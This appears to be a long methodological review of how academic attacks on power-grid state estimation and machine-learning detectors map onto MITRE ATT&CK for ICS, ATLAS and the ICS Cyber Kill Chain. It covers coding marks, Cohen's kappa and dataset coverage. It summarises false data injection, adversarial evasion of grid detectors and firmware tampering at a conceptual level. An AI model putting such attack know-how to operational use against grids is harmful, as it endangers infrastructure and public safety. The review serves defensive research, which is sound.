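| Watching the grid's current state | Monitor Process State | ICS |
| Rewriting readings on a communication link | Adversary-in-the-Middle, with Reporting Message | ICS |
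| Sending false readings from a compromised RTU | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | ICS |
| Changing readings in a control-centre database | Data Manipulation: Stored Data Manipulation | Enterprise |
| Giving operators a false picture of the grid | Manipulation of View | ICS |

Coders can reasonably disagree about some of these mappings. López-Morales and colleagues gave each attack a single technique, and they put one false data injection attack under Adversary-in-the-Middle. An attack that rewrites readings in transit fits both that technique, which describes the attacker's position between two devices, and Reporting Message, which describes what the attacker sends. Recording only one of them loses information.

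A match also doesn't show that the specific academic attack has been used in practice. Spoof Reporting Message covers any false telemetry, from one faked alarm to a coordinated set of readings that satisfies a = Hc, so a single incident with a faked alarm would be enough to justify the entry.

The entry lists five mitigations, including message authentication, network segmentation and lists of approved senders. These make it harder for an outsider to inject messages, but an RTU that the attacker has taken over is already an approved sender. Unlike the residual test, none of the five checks whether the readings are consistent with the physics of the grid. Academic papers on detecting false data mostly study what happens after an attacker has got past these mitigations.

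### Translating between versions

Before April 2026 the entry for false telemetry was a technique called Spoof Reporting Message. In version 19 MITRE introduced sub-techniques to the ICS matrix and reorganised some of the existing techniques. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists nine that it revoked and replaced with sub-techniques. They include:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 |
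|---|---|
| Spoof Reporting Message | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message |
| Unauthorized Command Message | Unauthorized Message: Command Message |
| Block Reporting Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message |
| System Firmware | Modify Firmware: System Firmware |

The ID numbers also changed. Unauthorized Command Message was T855 in the 2020 design paper and later became T0855. Its replacement is T1692.001, which readers will not find by searching the current matrix's active techniques for the old number.

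These changes can distort comparisons between reviews. An attack that sends both false readings and false commands counts as two techniques in version 18, but as one technique with two sub-techniques in version 19. A review that counts techniques using version 19 can therefore report fewer than one using version 18, even if the attacks are identical. The totals changed again between April and October, from 79 techniques and 18 sub-techniques in version 19 to 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in version 20.

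Every mapping therefore has to name the version it used, and anyone comparing mappings from different versions has to convert the older one to the newer version first. MITRE publishes detailed changelogs for this purpose. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with industry partners, also publishes a comparison of versions 18 and 19 that shows the old and new values of changed fields.

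### Steps that only the Enterprise matrix covers

The table of entries for false data injection has no row for calculating a = Hc, the central contribution of Liu and colleagues. This is because the attacker does the calculation before interacting with the control system, and the ICS matrix has no tactic for such preparation.

The Enterprise matrix covers preparation for an attack in two of its 15 tactics. Reconnaissance is researching a victim, and Resource Development includes building, buying or stealing the tools and accounts that an attack needs. Neither is among the 12 ICS tactics, so a mapping to the ICS matrix alone cannot show that a paper leaves out tool development. The mapping would have no entry for it whether the paper's attacker has a finished, tested tool or the paper never mentions tools.

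Even the Enterprise matrix only partly fills this gap. Its Resource Development tactic has techniques for creating malware and exploits, but none specifically for tuning an attack to one grid or testing it on matching equipment. Assante and Lee's attack development and validation phases describe that work better.

A coder also needs the Enterprise matrix to map the attacker's route into the operational network. Alexander and colleagues expect analysts to use it for the steps an attacker takes on ordinary computers, including the Windows and Linux machines that run control software. An attack on a forecasting model through its weather data supplier may not involve the ICS matrix.

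### ATLAS and attacks on trained models

MITRE catalogues attacks on trained models mainly in ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It designed neither the Enterprise matrix nor the ICS matrix around such attacks, although version 20 of ATT&CK adds some AI-focused techniques to Enterprise. ATLAS has the same structure of tactics and techniques as ATT&CK, with entries for poisoning training data, building a proxy of the target model, crafting adversarial inputs and evading a model. It also distinguishes kinds of access to a model, such as having the whole model or only being able to query it.

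ATLAS describes the experiments of Chen and colleagues well because it lists training their substitute model and using it to craft false inputs as separate techniques. The ICS matrix could record only that the attacker sent false readings, not whether the values were carefully chosen or random.

ATLAS also has a different evidence rule. It accepts realistic demonstrations by researchers and security teams as well as real incidents, so an academic attack is more likely to have a match there. For the same reason, a match in ATLAS is weaker evidence that criminals or hostile states use the technique.

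An attack on a grid model can require techniques from all three catalogues. For example, an attacker might want a learned detector to miss falsified meter readings. Researching the utility, preparing tools and getting through the office network are Enterprise techniques. Reaching the control equipment, learning how the grid is connected and sending the false readings belong to the ICS matrix. Training a substitute detector and choosing readings that it misclassifies belong to ATLAS. A paper might carry out only the ATLAS steps in full, and mapping it to ATLAS alone would make it appear to carry out nearly the whole attack.

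Combining frameworks is common. *SoK* (Roy, Panaousis and colleagues, 2023), a review of how researchers and companies use ATT&CK, found several studies that combined it with the cyber kill chain or other frameworks. But the catalogues overlap, so a coder who adds up matches across them will count some actions twice. For instance, sending a falsified reading to a detector is an unauthorized message in the ICS matrix and part of an evasion attack in ATLAS.

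### A proposal to add physical effects

Mc Cabe and Houmb (2026), in *Enhancing the MITRE ATT&CK Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that the ICS matrix says too little about the physical process. They studied four hacking groups with links to Russia, including Sandworm, which attacked Ukraine's grid. They first expected to find attacks made directly on sensors and other field devices, but found none. The groups had usually come in through office systems. Mc Cabe and Houmb therefore turned to what the matrix leaves out about the process and the consequences of an attack, partly inspired by the TU Delft chain, and made six suggestions:

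- **Social impact:** a technique for attacks whose consequences reach society or human safety.
- **Cascading effect:** a technique for making one failure spread through a connected system.
- **Exploiting process control:** a new tactic for using knowledge of the process to cause disruption.
- **State manipulation:** a technique under that tactic, for changing a physical state such as grid frequency at a harmful moment.
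- **Inhibit recovery:** a technique for delaying the return to normal operation, for instance by corrupting backup configurations.
- **Scope of the matrix:** a clearer treatment of the boundary between control systems and the physical equipment they control.

Mc Cabe and Houmb discussed these with four cybersecurity professionals in Norway. All four supported social impact and inhibit recovery. Three supported the new tactic, though participants thought such attacks would need a highly skilled, probably state-backed attacker. Participants generally accepted cascading effect but disagreed about how likely it was. Only one supported state manipulation, and participants said little about scope. Mc Cabe and Houmb conclude that four of the six have support.

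Four interviews are thin evidence, and Mc Cabe and Houmb call the study exploratory and note that it cannot validate the changes. They also inferred from the conversation how strongly each person agreed. Some suggestions have more support from real attacks than others. Sandworm hindered recovery in 2015 by destroying data and firmware. For cascading effects, Mc Cabe and Houmb rely partly on the blackouts in Texas in 2021 and Spain in 2025, which they do not attribute to cyberattacks. Those blackouts show that a disturbance can spread through a grid, but not that an attacker can plan one.

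The proposal would help with papers that simulate physical consequences, since a coder could distinguish a local outage from a cascade. It adds no tactic for tool development and no technique for deceiving a trained model. MITRE had not adopted the new tactic by version 20, which still has 12 tactics. Mc Cabe and Houmb worked from version 16, so their technique ID for unauthorized command messages, T0855, was out of date about two months after they published.

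Their interviews are more informative about how people use ATT&CK at work. Several participants wanted the Enterprise and ICS parts better integrated, because Windows and similar systems run at almost every level of an industrial network. One of them, who worked on Level 2 equipment, used only the Enterprise matrix because most of that equipment ran Windows.

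## How to map an attack paper onto the frameworks

To map a paper, a reader goes through the steps its attacker would have to take and records how the researchers dealt with each one. People who do this kind of work call it coding, and the reader a coder. A second coder should be able to repeat the work and get nearly the same record, so the procedure has to settle in advance what to look for and what counts as evidence. It has four parts:

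1. State the attack that the researchers claim.
2. List what the attack needs.
3. Place each need on the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and in ATT&CK for ICS.
4. Give each need one of five marks, according to how the paper deals with it.

### The claim and its needs

The coder maps the claim that the paper's experiments test, which may be narrower than the claim in its introduction. For example, Liu and colleagues mention blackouts but test only whether an attacker can shift a state estimate without setting off the alarm. The coder states the tested claim in one sentence that names the altered data, the software that reads it and the false output. If a paper contains two attacks, the coder makes a separate record for each.

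The coder also has to choose which version of the paper to map. Someone who reads the 2009 paper by Liu and colleagues together with the 2011 journal version could attribute arguments to the 2009 paper that appear only in the later one.

For most attacks on grid software, the list of needs covers:

- which data the attacker must read, and which they must change
- where in the grid's systems they do so
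- how long they need each kind of access
- what they must know about the grid
- what they must know about the target model

Machine learning papers often describe the attacker by goal, capability and knowledge, which don't match this list. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), the attacker's capability is a limit on how far each input can move, with settings from 0.01 to 0.5 standard deviations. A coder can learn from this how large the change can be, but not which device the attacker controls. The same threat model includes an attack that flips 5, 10 or 20% of the training labels at random, "with no attacker knowledge". The list should still include write access to wherever the operator stores the labels, because the attacker needs it to flip them.

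Knowledge of the target model can also require access that is easy to overlook. The attacker in *HKD-ACPA* (2026) sends no live queries to the detector and has only local measurements and the detector's past outputs. This requires less access than querying the detector at will, but someone still has to obtain those outputs from the operator's records.

A coder must also distinguish the researchers' access from the attacker's. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) altered data from a small laboratory power system and lowered the performance of two attack detectors by 16 and 20 percentage points. They call the attack grey-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge, because they did not know the target model but did "have access to the full training dataset". A real attacker would first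 have to get that data.

The data set also shows why the list has to name each source of data. Of its 128 features, 116 are electrical measurements and 12 come from control-panel logs, relay logs and intrusion alerts. An attacker who has to change both kinds needs write access to the logs as well as the measurements.

In the third step, the coder writes the kill chain phase and the closest ATT&CK entry beside each need, and notes the ATT&CK version. "None" is a valid entry, for example for calculating false readings, which the ICS matrix doesn't cover.

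The ATT&CK entry should follow from what the attacker does, because different actions can have the same effect. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that in data from industrial plants, a changed valve position doesn't prove that someone sent an unauthorized command. Similarly, a wrong state estimate doesn't show whether the attacker changed readings in a substation, on a communication link or in a database, and these have different entries. If the researchers don't say where the change happens, the coder lists the possible entries without choosing one.

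### Five marks

The marks are this reference's own scheme, not an established standard:

| Mark | When the coder gives it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The researchers carried out the step in a form that would work unchanged against the target they describe. |
| Emulated | They carried it out on a stand-in, such as a simulated grid, a laboratory network or a model they trained themselves. |
| Argued for | They did not carry it out, but they name a way to do it and give a reason or source for thinking it would work. |
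| Assumed without argument | The attack needs the step, and the researchers neither carried it out nor argued for it. |
| Not needed | The attack as claimed works without the step, and the coder can describe how. |

An assumed stage, meaning a step that the attack needs but the paper doesn't carry out, gets either the third or the fourth mark.

"Emulated" and "assumed" are hardest to tell apart when the attack step is writing false data into the grid's systems. Every experiment has to feed altered values to the software, and researchers usually do this by editing a file. This counts as assuming the attacker's write access, because otherwise every experiment would count as emulating it. The step is "emulated" only if the researchers change the data the way an attacker would, for instance by rewriting a message on a test network.

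*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) simulates two kinds of attacker. The first edits the detector's input features directly. The paper treats the results as an upper limit on the damage, because such edits may not correspond to anything an attacker could do to a grid. The second changes the state of a 14-bus model grid, and the researchers recalculate all the measurements from the new state, so the readings obey the power-flow equations. The second simulation is better evidence that suitable false readings exist, but neither is evidence that someone could write those readings into a utility's equipment, so the writing step gets the same mark in both cases.

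"Not needed" has to be separate from "assumed" because a paper can omit a step for either reason. For example, ten papers might omit lateral movement. In six of them the attacker tampers by hand with a single meter, and in the other four the attacker edits a database in the control centre. A coder with only one mark for omitted steps would report that all ten leave out lateral movement, when only four of the attacks need it. The difference also matters to a utility because dividing its network into segments could stop those four attacks but not the other six.

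The threat model in *AdaptoNet* (2026), a paper on attack detection, needs three different marks. In one of its attacks, the attackers block measurements instead of falsifying them, because calculating false values that fit the physics of the grid would take too much computation. They have no use for a detailed model of the grid, so that knowledge is "not needed". The paper cites earlier work on flooding communication links to show that blocking is achievable, so blocking is "argued for". The attackers must also trip a power line. The flooding citation doesn't support that step, so it would be "assumed" unless the paper argues for it separately.

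### Comparison with a published threat model

*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues, 2021) combines ATT&CK for ICS with a description of the attacker. Its threat model has ten headings. Four describe the attacker: knowledge, access, resources, and whether the attacker wants one specific wrong result or any wrong result. The other six describe the attack, and three of these (functional level, asset and technique) come from ATT&CK. The model includes only eight ATT&CK techniques, all common in energy systems.

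The first of their four case studies is an attack on the firmware of a solar inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's output to alternating current. The inverter belongs to a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The altered firmware scales down the inverter's voltage and current readings and adds an oscillation to them. In the simulation, the inverter's output became unstable and it disconnected from the microgrid. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the attack as follows:

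| Heading | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Oblivious | The attacker has no model of the system |
| Access | Possession | The attacker has physical access to the device |
| Specificity | Non-targeted | Any wrong result will do |
| Resources | Class I or II | From few resources to state funding |
| Frequency | Iterative | The attacker has to repeat the attack |
| Reproducibility | Multiple times | Repetition is possible before discovery |
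| Functional level | Level 1 | Local control equipment |
| Asset | Programmable logic controller | The inverter's controller |
| Technique | Modify control logic | The attacker changes the device's code |
| Premise | Physical or cyber | Tampering with the device, or malicious commands |

Every heading in the threat model has an entry, but Zografopoulos and colleagues did not break into an inverter. They explain that they assumed an attacker who could already compromise the device, so they did not need to model the communication network. The "possession" entry would be the same if they had opened a real inverter and replaced its firmware. The threat model records only what the attacker has, so the five marks are needed to record how much of that the researchers showed. Here, access to the inverter is marked "assumed without argument" and the effect of the altered firmware is marked "emulated".

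The difficulty of access does enter their risk score, which is the probability of the threat multiplied by its damage. They rate the probability as medium (2, where high is 3) because a severe effect on the grid would require access to many devices at once. For the damage, they multiply the priority of each of four objectives by the attack's impact on it and add the results: 4 × 1 for health and safety, 3 × 1 for uninterrupted service, 2 × 1 for equipment damage and legal penalties, and 1 × 2 for profit. This gives a damage of 11 and a risk of 22. Rating the probability as 1 would have halved the risk without any change to the experiment, so about half of the score depends on a judgement about steps that the study leaves out.

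Zografopoulos and colleagues test more of the intrusion in their third case study, a command-delay attack. They connected a simulated microgrid to an emulated communication network and delayed the messages between the microgrid's controller and a circuit breaker. Interfering with the messages is therefore "emulated", but getting into the network is still "assumed".

A coder can combine the two schemes by using the headings for knowledge, access and resources as a checklist when listing what an attack requires, then adding a mark to each entry. The ten headings don't include persistence, lateral movement or testing, so the coder has to add those from the kill chain and ATT&CK.

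### Three papers coded

The table codes three attacks using ATT&CK version 20. The first is the 2009 attack on state estimation, and the second is Chen and colleagues' attack on a neural network that classifies voltage signals. The third is from *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026). They trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate real data, to produce false readings that mislead state estimation and get past ten machine-learning detectors.

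In the table, "Assumed" means "assumed without argument", and "Act" is the last phase of Stage 1. An asterisk marks a cell on which careful coders could disagree.

| Step | Kill chain phase; ATT&CK entry | Liu and colleagues, 2009 | Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Islam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model, quoted | | "inject malicious measurements into compromised meters" | "the attacker can only change the input samples" | "observes present and historical readings of the compromised sensors only" |
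| First foothold | Planning to cyber intrusion; Initial Access | Assumed* | Assumed | Assumed |
| Command channel | Management and enablement; Command and Control | Not needed* | Not needed* | Assumed* |
| Keeping the foothold | Act; Persistence | Assumed* | Not needed* | Assumed* |
| Reaching other systems | Act; Lateral Movement | Not needed* | Not needed* | Assumed* |
| Knowledge of the grid | Act; Data from Information Repositories | Argued for* | Not needed | Emulated* |
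| Past or live readings | Act; Monitor Process State | Not needed | Assumed* | Assumed |
| Knowledge of the target model | Act; none in the ICS matrix | Not needed | Emulated* | Not needed |
| Calculating false values | Attack development and tuning; none | Demonstrated* | Emulated* | Emulated |
| Testing | Validation; none | Emulated* | Emulated* | Emulated* |
| Writing false values | ICS attack; Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Argued for* | Assumed | Assumed* |

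Several of these cells depend on the attacker's route. If the researchers describe a route, the coder uses it. If they don't, the coder uses the route with the fewest separate break-ins that gives the attacker the access the researchers describe.

Liu and colleagues (2009) name two ways of changing the readings: physically tampering with the meters, and manipulating the data before the control centre uses them. The table follows the first because they count individual meters in their experiments. An attacker who tampers with meters doesn't have to move from one computer to another, so lateral movement is "not needed". A coder who chose the second route would mark it "assumed".

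The attacker doesn't need a command channel either. In the linear model, the amount to add to each reading stays the same whatever the grid is doing, so the attacker could set it once at each meter and leave. The attacker does need persistence when tampering with the meters one after another. With ten meters, the attacker has to keep control of the first nine until the tenth is ready, because an incomplete injection would usually raise the residual. A coder who assumes ten accomplices acting at once could reasonably write "not needed" for persistence.

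To show that attackers could write the false values, Liu and colleagues mention an online video that teaches people to manipulate household electricity meters. They find it conceivable that attackers could do the same to the grid's own meters "if they have access" to them. The analogy is weak because the two kinds of meter differ. It supports the ability to change a meter, but they assume access, so the table has "assumed" in the first row and "argued for" in the last. A stricter coder would write "assumed" in both.

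Liu and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could learn the grid's configuration from satellite photographs, by deceiving staff, or from a commercial mapping system that covers North America's power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines. This need is coded "argued for" because they name specific sources. However, the matrix H also depends on the electrical properties of the lines, and they do not say that any of these sources would provide them. A coder who requires an argument to cover the whole need would therefore write "assumed".

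The calculation is marked "demonstrated" because the proof holds for any grid that uses the linear model. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack search on a 300-bus model grid, where an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find an injection that changes at most four meters. A coder whose target is a nonlinear estimator would mark this cell lower.

Chen and colleagues describe two attacks that need separate records, and the table covers only the one on the voltage classifier. They don't specify the attacker's route. The route with the fewest break-ins is to compromise the single device that records the signal and run the attack there. On this route, lateral movement and a command channel are "not needed". If the attacker can reach only the server that runs the classifier, both could become "assumed".

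Persistence is "not needed" because each altered signal is a separate attack, so one visit is enough. This holds only if the attacker already has training data. If the attacker collects the data from the same device over several weeks, persistence becomes "assumed".

The attacker knows nothing about the target model but relies on the substitute to find the right changes. That row is marked "emulated" rather than "not needed" because the researchers built both models. The substitute requires correctly labeled signals, which their algorithm takes as an input. The table marks this data "assumed" because Chen and colleagues describe access to it without saying how the attacker gets it, though a coder might write "not needed" if they consider such data easy to find or produce.

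The calculation also uses the correct label of the signal that the attacker wants to change. For the classifier, this label is easy to get, since a technician could recognise the disturbance by eye, and some coders would call the calculation "demonstrated". The table lists it as "emulated" because Chen and colleagues show that the method works on their own data and model but do not prove that it works on others. Their second target is a model that forecasts a building's energy use, for which the correct answer is the building's true consumption. An attacker may not have that figure at the moment of the attack, so the second record needs an extra row.

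**Islam and colleagues** describe an attacker who doesn't know how the grid is connected and learns approximate relationships between power, voltage and angle from past readings. The table marks knowledge of the grid as "emulated" rather than "not needed" because, although nobody steals a grid model, the attack relies on an approximation of one, which the researchers obtained from simulated readings. This attacker needs less prior knowledge than the one in the 2009 paper but more access, because learning the relationships takes a history of readings from every compromised sensor.

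That history is also why persistence is "assumed". Islam and colleagues ran their simulation on a year of hourly demand data. An attacker who gathers readings by listening might have to stay in the system for months, though one who steals an archive could leave at once. Lateral movement is "assumed" because the sensors are at many substations, and entering each one separately would take more break-ins than entering once and moving between them. The command channel is "assumed" because the attacker has to combine readings from all these sensors and coordinate the changes. Software inside the utility's network could do this without outside instructions, and a coder who has that in mind would write "not needed".

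In the last row, Islam and colleagues do argue that an outsider rarely controls every sensor and that earlier studies were unrealistic to assume it. This is a good reason to study attackers with partial access, but it doesn't explain how an attacker gets write access to even one sensor, so the mark is "assumed". The amount of access also belongs in the record. Islam and colleagues report that their false readings evaded the detectors 84% of the time, but this is an average over attackers who control 10, 30, 60 and 100% of the sensors, so it includes the full control that they consider rare.

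The teams behind all three papers tested their false values on simulated grids or on models they had trained themselves, so the testing cell for each paper is "emulated". A coder who expects the testing row to include the means of writing the values into real equipment could write "assumed" in all three cells. The table lists testing and the means of writing the values in separate rows so that a single omission isn't counted twice.

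### Agreement between coders

With so many debatable cells, two coders will not always agree, and even a single team can be inconsistent. In their delayed-command study, Zografopoulos and colleagues put the attack at Level 1 in the summary table but write in the text that such attacks commonly target Level 2. Their definitions allow both levels because the attacked asset is a control server, which they describe as covering the functions of local controllers and of the communication servers above them.

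The simplest measure of agreement is the share of papers on which two coders give the same mark. It can be misleading when one mark is very common. In an invented example, two coders judge how 20 papers deal with initial access:

| | Coder B: assumed | Coder B: argued for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: assumed** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **Coder A: argued for** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

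Coders A and B agree on 15 of the 20 papers, or 75%. But both write "assumed" most of the time, so they would often agree even without reading the papers. If coder A assigned "assumed" at random to 75% of the papers and coder B to 70%, they would both write "assumed" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of them and "argued for" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 60%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improve on chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

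κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. The figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only 20 papers, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.85.

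Kappa depends on how common each mark is. If the coders had agreed on "assumed" for 8 papers and on "argued for" for 7, with the same five disagreements, agreement would still be 75% but kappa would be 0.50. A review should therefore publish the full table of marks alongside kappa. It should also calculate kappa separately for each step, because agreement on easy steps can hide disagreement on hard ones.

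In the example, all five disagreements are about whether the researchers argued for a step. Four rules would settle many such cases:

- **A way and a reason.** "Argued for" requires a named way of carrying out the step and a reason to think it would work on the equipment in question. A sentence that says only that an attacker "may compromise" a device gets "assumed".
- **Checked citations.** A citation counts as an argument only if the coder has opened the cited work and found that it deals with the same step on similar equipment.
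- **No credit for caution.** Liu and colleagues write that treating meter manipulation as impossible would give a false sense of security. This is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't help to show that an attacker could do it.
- **A quotation for each mark.** The coder copies out the sentence that supports "argued for". If there is no such sentence, the mark is "assumed". For "not needed", the coder writes a sentence that describes the attack working without the step.

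If these rules led both coders to write "assumed" for four of the five disputed papers, agreement would rise to 95% and kappa to about 0.83. The coders should test the rules on a few papers outside the sample, revise the rules, and then code the sample separately. They should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences, since discussion can produce agreement on any set of marks. High agreement doesn't prove that the marks are right, because two coders who both count every citation as an argument will agree often and give the papers too much credit.

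Automated coding needs the same checks. Kampourakis and colleagues had a language model assign ATT&CK techniques to changes in data recorded at a water-treatment test plant. In three runs with the same settings, it identified between five and seven of the ten attack episodes. Research papers should be easier to code than plant data because they describe the attacker's actions in words. Even so, anyone who uses a language model for this should run it several times, report how much the marks vary and compare them with a human coder's.

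## What published mappings have found

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have mapped the papers on attacks against machine learning in power grids onto the ICS Cyber Kill Chain or ATT&CK for ICS. The closest studies cover attacks on industrial controllers, attacks on power grids in general, and the recorded traffic used to train attack detectors. These studies count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

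### Attacks on programmable logic controllers

López-Morales and colleagues produced the most detailed count of attack research and built the ICS² Matrix to classify it. They searched academic libraries, white papers and technical reports, then followed the citations in what they found. They included papers that mentioned PLCs, proposed an attack or a defence, and tested it in an experiment with at least one PLC. They found 133 such papers from 2007 to 2023, with 119 attack methods and 70 defence methods. For each attack, they recorded one technique, the access and knowledge it requires, and the damage it could do.

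Most of the attacks fall under five of the matrix's 14 tactics: Impair Process Control, Inhibit Response Function, Exfiltration, Collection and Persistence. In a heading, López-Morales and colleagues describe "little to no research" on Command and Control, Lateral Movement, Evasion, Credential Access and Initial Access. This is more accurate than their statement in the passage below it that these tactics "have not been investigated". Their tables list two attacks under Supply Chain Compromise (a way of gaining initial access), one under Lateral Tool Transfer, and several attacks on passwords under Brute Force.

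López-Morales and colleagues suggest that researchers may have avoided these tactics because they are too specific. Command and Control, for example, includes techniques that depend on particular network ports and protocols. This explanation is plausible for Command and Control but less so for Initial Access, because phishing works in much the same way at many companies.

The number of techniques under each tactic doesn't explain the pattern either. Impair Process Control is among the most studied tactics, but it had only five techniques in an earlier release of MITRE's ICS matrix, while Initial Access had 12. The counts would, however, lead one to expect more attacks under Inhibit Response Function, which had 14 techniques, than under Command and Control, which had three.

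The way López-Morales and colleagues chose and coded the papers probably accounts for much of the gap. A study of phishing at a utility would rarely include the PLC experiment needed to qualify. And because each attack is coded with only one technique, the count leaves out the steps that lead up to it. If a paper's attacker logs in with a stolen password, crosses into the operational network and rewrites a PLC's program, the paper would probably count once, under the rewritten program. The low count for initial access therefore shows only that PLC researchers seldom make it their main contribution, not how many of them assume it, argue for it or describe attacks that don't need it.

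The review does record where the attacker has to be, on a scale of four access levels:

| Access level | Where the attacker is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anywhere with an internet connection to the PLC |
| 1 | On the local network of the supervisory computers |
| 2 | On the network between the PLC and its sensors and actuators |
| 3 | At the PLC itself |

A level does not specify how the attacker got there. Reaching level 0 may take few steps. In September 2023, López-Morales and colleagues ran a preliminary search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which suggested that more than 6,500 PLCs were publicly accessible. An attack on one of these would be an example of the Stage 1 bypass that Assante and Lee describe. However, level 0 also includes PLCs that a remote control centre reaches over a private network, and an attacker would first have to break into that network.

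### Persistence on a controller

Persistence is one of the five best-covered tactics in the PLC review, so academic work does not skip it everywhere. This coverage is largely a result of how the ICS matrix defines the tactic. Changes to a PLC's program or firmware, the built-in software that connects programs to hardware, count as persistence because they can survive a restart. Lekidis (2023) also puts both kinds of change under persistence in *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems*, a study of attacks on electrical power systems. PLC researchers have studied these changes for years. Harvey, the most cited firmware attack in the review, changes the readings a PLC receives and the commands it sends.

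This kind of persistence keeps a change in place on one device. It wouldn't be enough for the attacker Islam and colleagues describe, who needs access to sensors at many substations.

The PLC findings are more relevant to false data injection in the linear model because altered firmware could keep adding a fixed amount to a reading. A paper on such an attack could cite firmware research to argue for persistence if the equipment is similar. That condition matters because the researchers tested 95 of the 119 attacks (80%) on a single PLC model.

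### Attacks that need no knowledge of the plant

López-Morales and colleagues also rated how much an attacker must know about the plant around the PLC. They found that 97 of the 119 attacks (82%) require no such knowledge. They divide these 97 by the immediate damage an attack could do:

| Damage | Meaning | Attacks that need no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The attacker gains information or access, and the process carries on as before | 35 |
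| Substantial | The attacker stops some or all of the process | 54 |
| Severe | The attacker covertly controls the process | 8 |

They conclude that attackers might be able to cause serious trouble at power grids and chemical plants without spending time on reconnaissance. The numbers support this for attacks that stop a process, since flooding a PLC with traffic requires little more than its network address. But only eight of the 97 attacks give the attacker covert control, which is consistent with Assante and Lee's difficulty scale.

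The 82% figure is a poor guide to attacks on grid machine learning. These attacks are mostly meant to produce a specific false output, and the PLC attacks most like them require more knowledge. López-Morales and colleagues rate CaFDI, a false data injection attack, as requiring partial knowledge because the attacker needs some information about the substation's configuration. They rate SABOT as requiring extensive knowledge because the attacker has to write a specification of the system's behavior.

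### A mapping for a nine-bus grid

Biebel and colleagues (2025) mapped attacks on a power grid rather than on a single type of device. According to *Identifying key attacks on an IEEE 9-Bus System*, a summary from their research group, ISES, at Munich University of Applied Sciences, they began with a standard nine-bus test grid. The test grid is an electrical model with no computers or networks to attack, so they built a cybersecurity model from it and identified the standards and protocols for monitoring and control. They then mapped CVE records, which are public entries for known software flaws, and attack techniques from the literature onto the ICS matrix.

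The threats that came up most often were denial of service, unauthorized command messages and man-in-the-middle attacks (which MITRE calls Adversary-in-the-Middle). All three disturb or take over communication with equipment, but none gives an attacker a way into the utility. An attacker in the middle could also send false reporting messages, but these came up less often.

According to the summary, the literature and the CVE records emphasise different techniques, but it gives no counts and doesn't name the techniques that differ. Some difference would be expected, because a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product, while a researcher can study an attack, such as a = Hc, that exploits the design of a calculation and needs no product flaw. The CVE records are also weak evidence of what attackers do, because a publicly known flaw may never have been exploited.

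### Power-system studies that include the early steps

Some power system studies include the steps that the PLC review found rare. The case study in *Analysing a multi-stage cyber threat and its impact on the power system* (Al Homoud, 2025) follows the steps of ATT&CK and implements initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. It also marks where in the sequence defenders could prevent, detect or respond to the attack.

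Lekidis, who works for Greece's Public Power Corporation, demonstrated attack techniques at one of its power plants. The techniques let him execute commands remotely on smart meters and on the PLCs that operate a generator. He sorts the techniques into ten tactics, one of which covers deceiving operators, as MITRE's discarded Operator Evasion tactic did.

Two examples show that power-system researchers sometimes include the intrusion, but they are too few to estimate how often. Lekidis could work in a plant that his employer owns, an advantage that most academics lack.

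### What attack detection datasets contain

Many models in the grid literature are attack detectors, which researchers usually train and test on public datasets. If a dataset contains no lateral movement, tests on it cannot show whether a detector would notice an intruder moving laterally. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2023) counts 130 new detection methods for industrial systems in 2021 and reports widespread problems with the diversity of datasets across 609 publications.

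Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, mapped 83 datasets onto both frameworks. They took the datasets from 18 earlier studies, most of them surveys. For ATT&CK, they combined the tactics into three groups:

- **Reconnaissance and Staging** covers the earlier tactics, such as Initial Access, Persistence, Lateral Movement and Collection.
- **OT Disruption** covers Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control. OT stands for operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.
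- **Impact** is MITRE's tactic of the same name.

A dataset can belong to several groups. For the kill chain, they coded each dataset as Stage 1, Stage 2 or cross-stage.

About half of the datasets come from general computer networks or household devices, where the levels of an industrial system don't apply. The right-hand column below therefore covers only the 41 datasets to which Kampourakis and colleagues assigned an industrial level.

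| Coded as | All 83 datasets | 41 industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and Staging | 46 (55%) | 22 (54%) |
| OT Disruption | 71 (86%) | 36 (88%) |
| Impact | 20 (24%) | 13 (32%) |
| Stage 1 | 19 (23%) | 2 (5%) |
| Stage 2 | 48 (58%) | 29 (71%) |
| Cross-stage | 7 (8%) | 6 (15%) |
| No stage | 9 (11%) | 4 (10%) |

The industrial datasets are even more concentrated on Stage 2 than the whole collection. Nearly all the Stage 1 datasets come from outside industrial systems, so they show how intruders behave on other networks but not how they reach control equipment.

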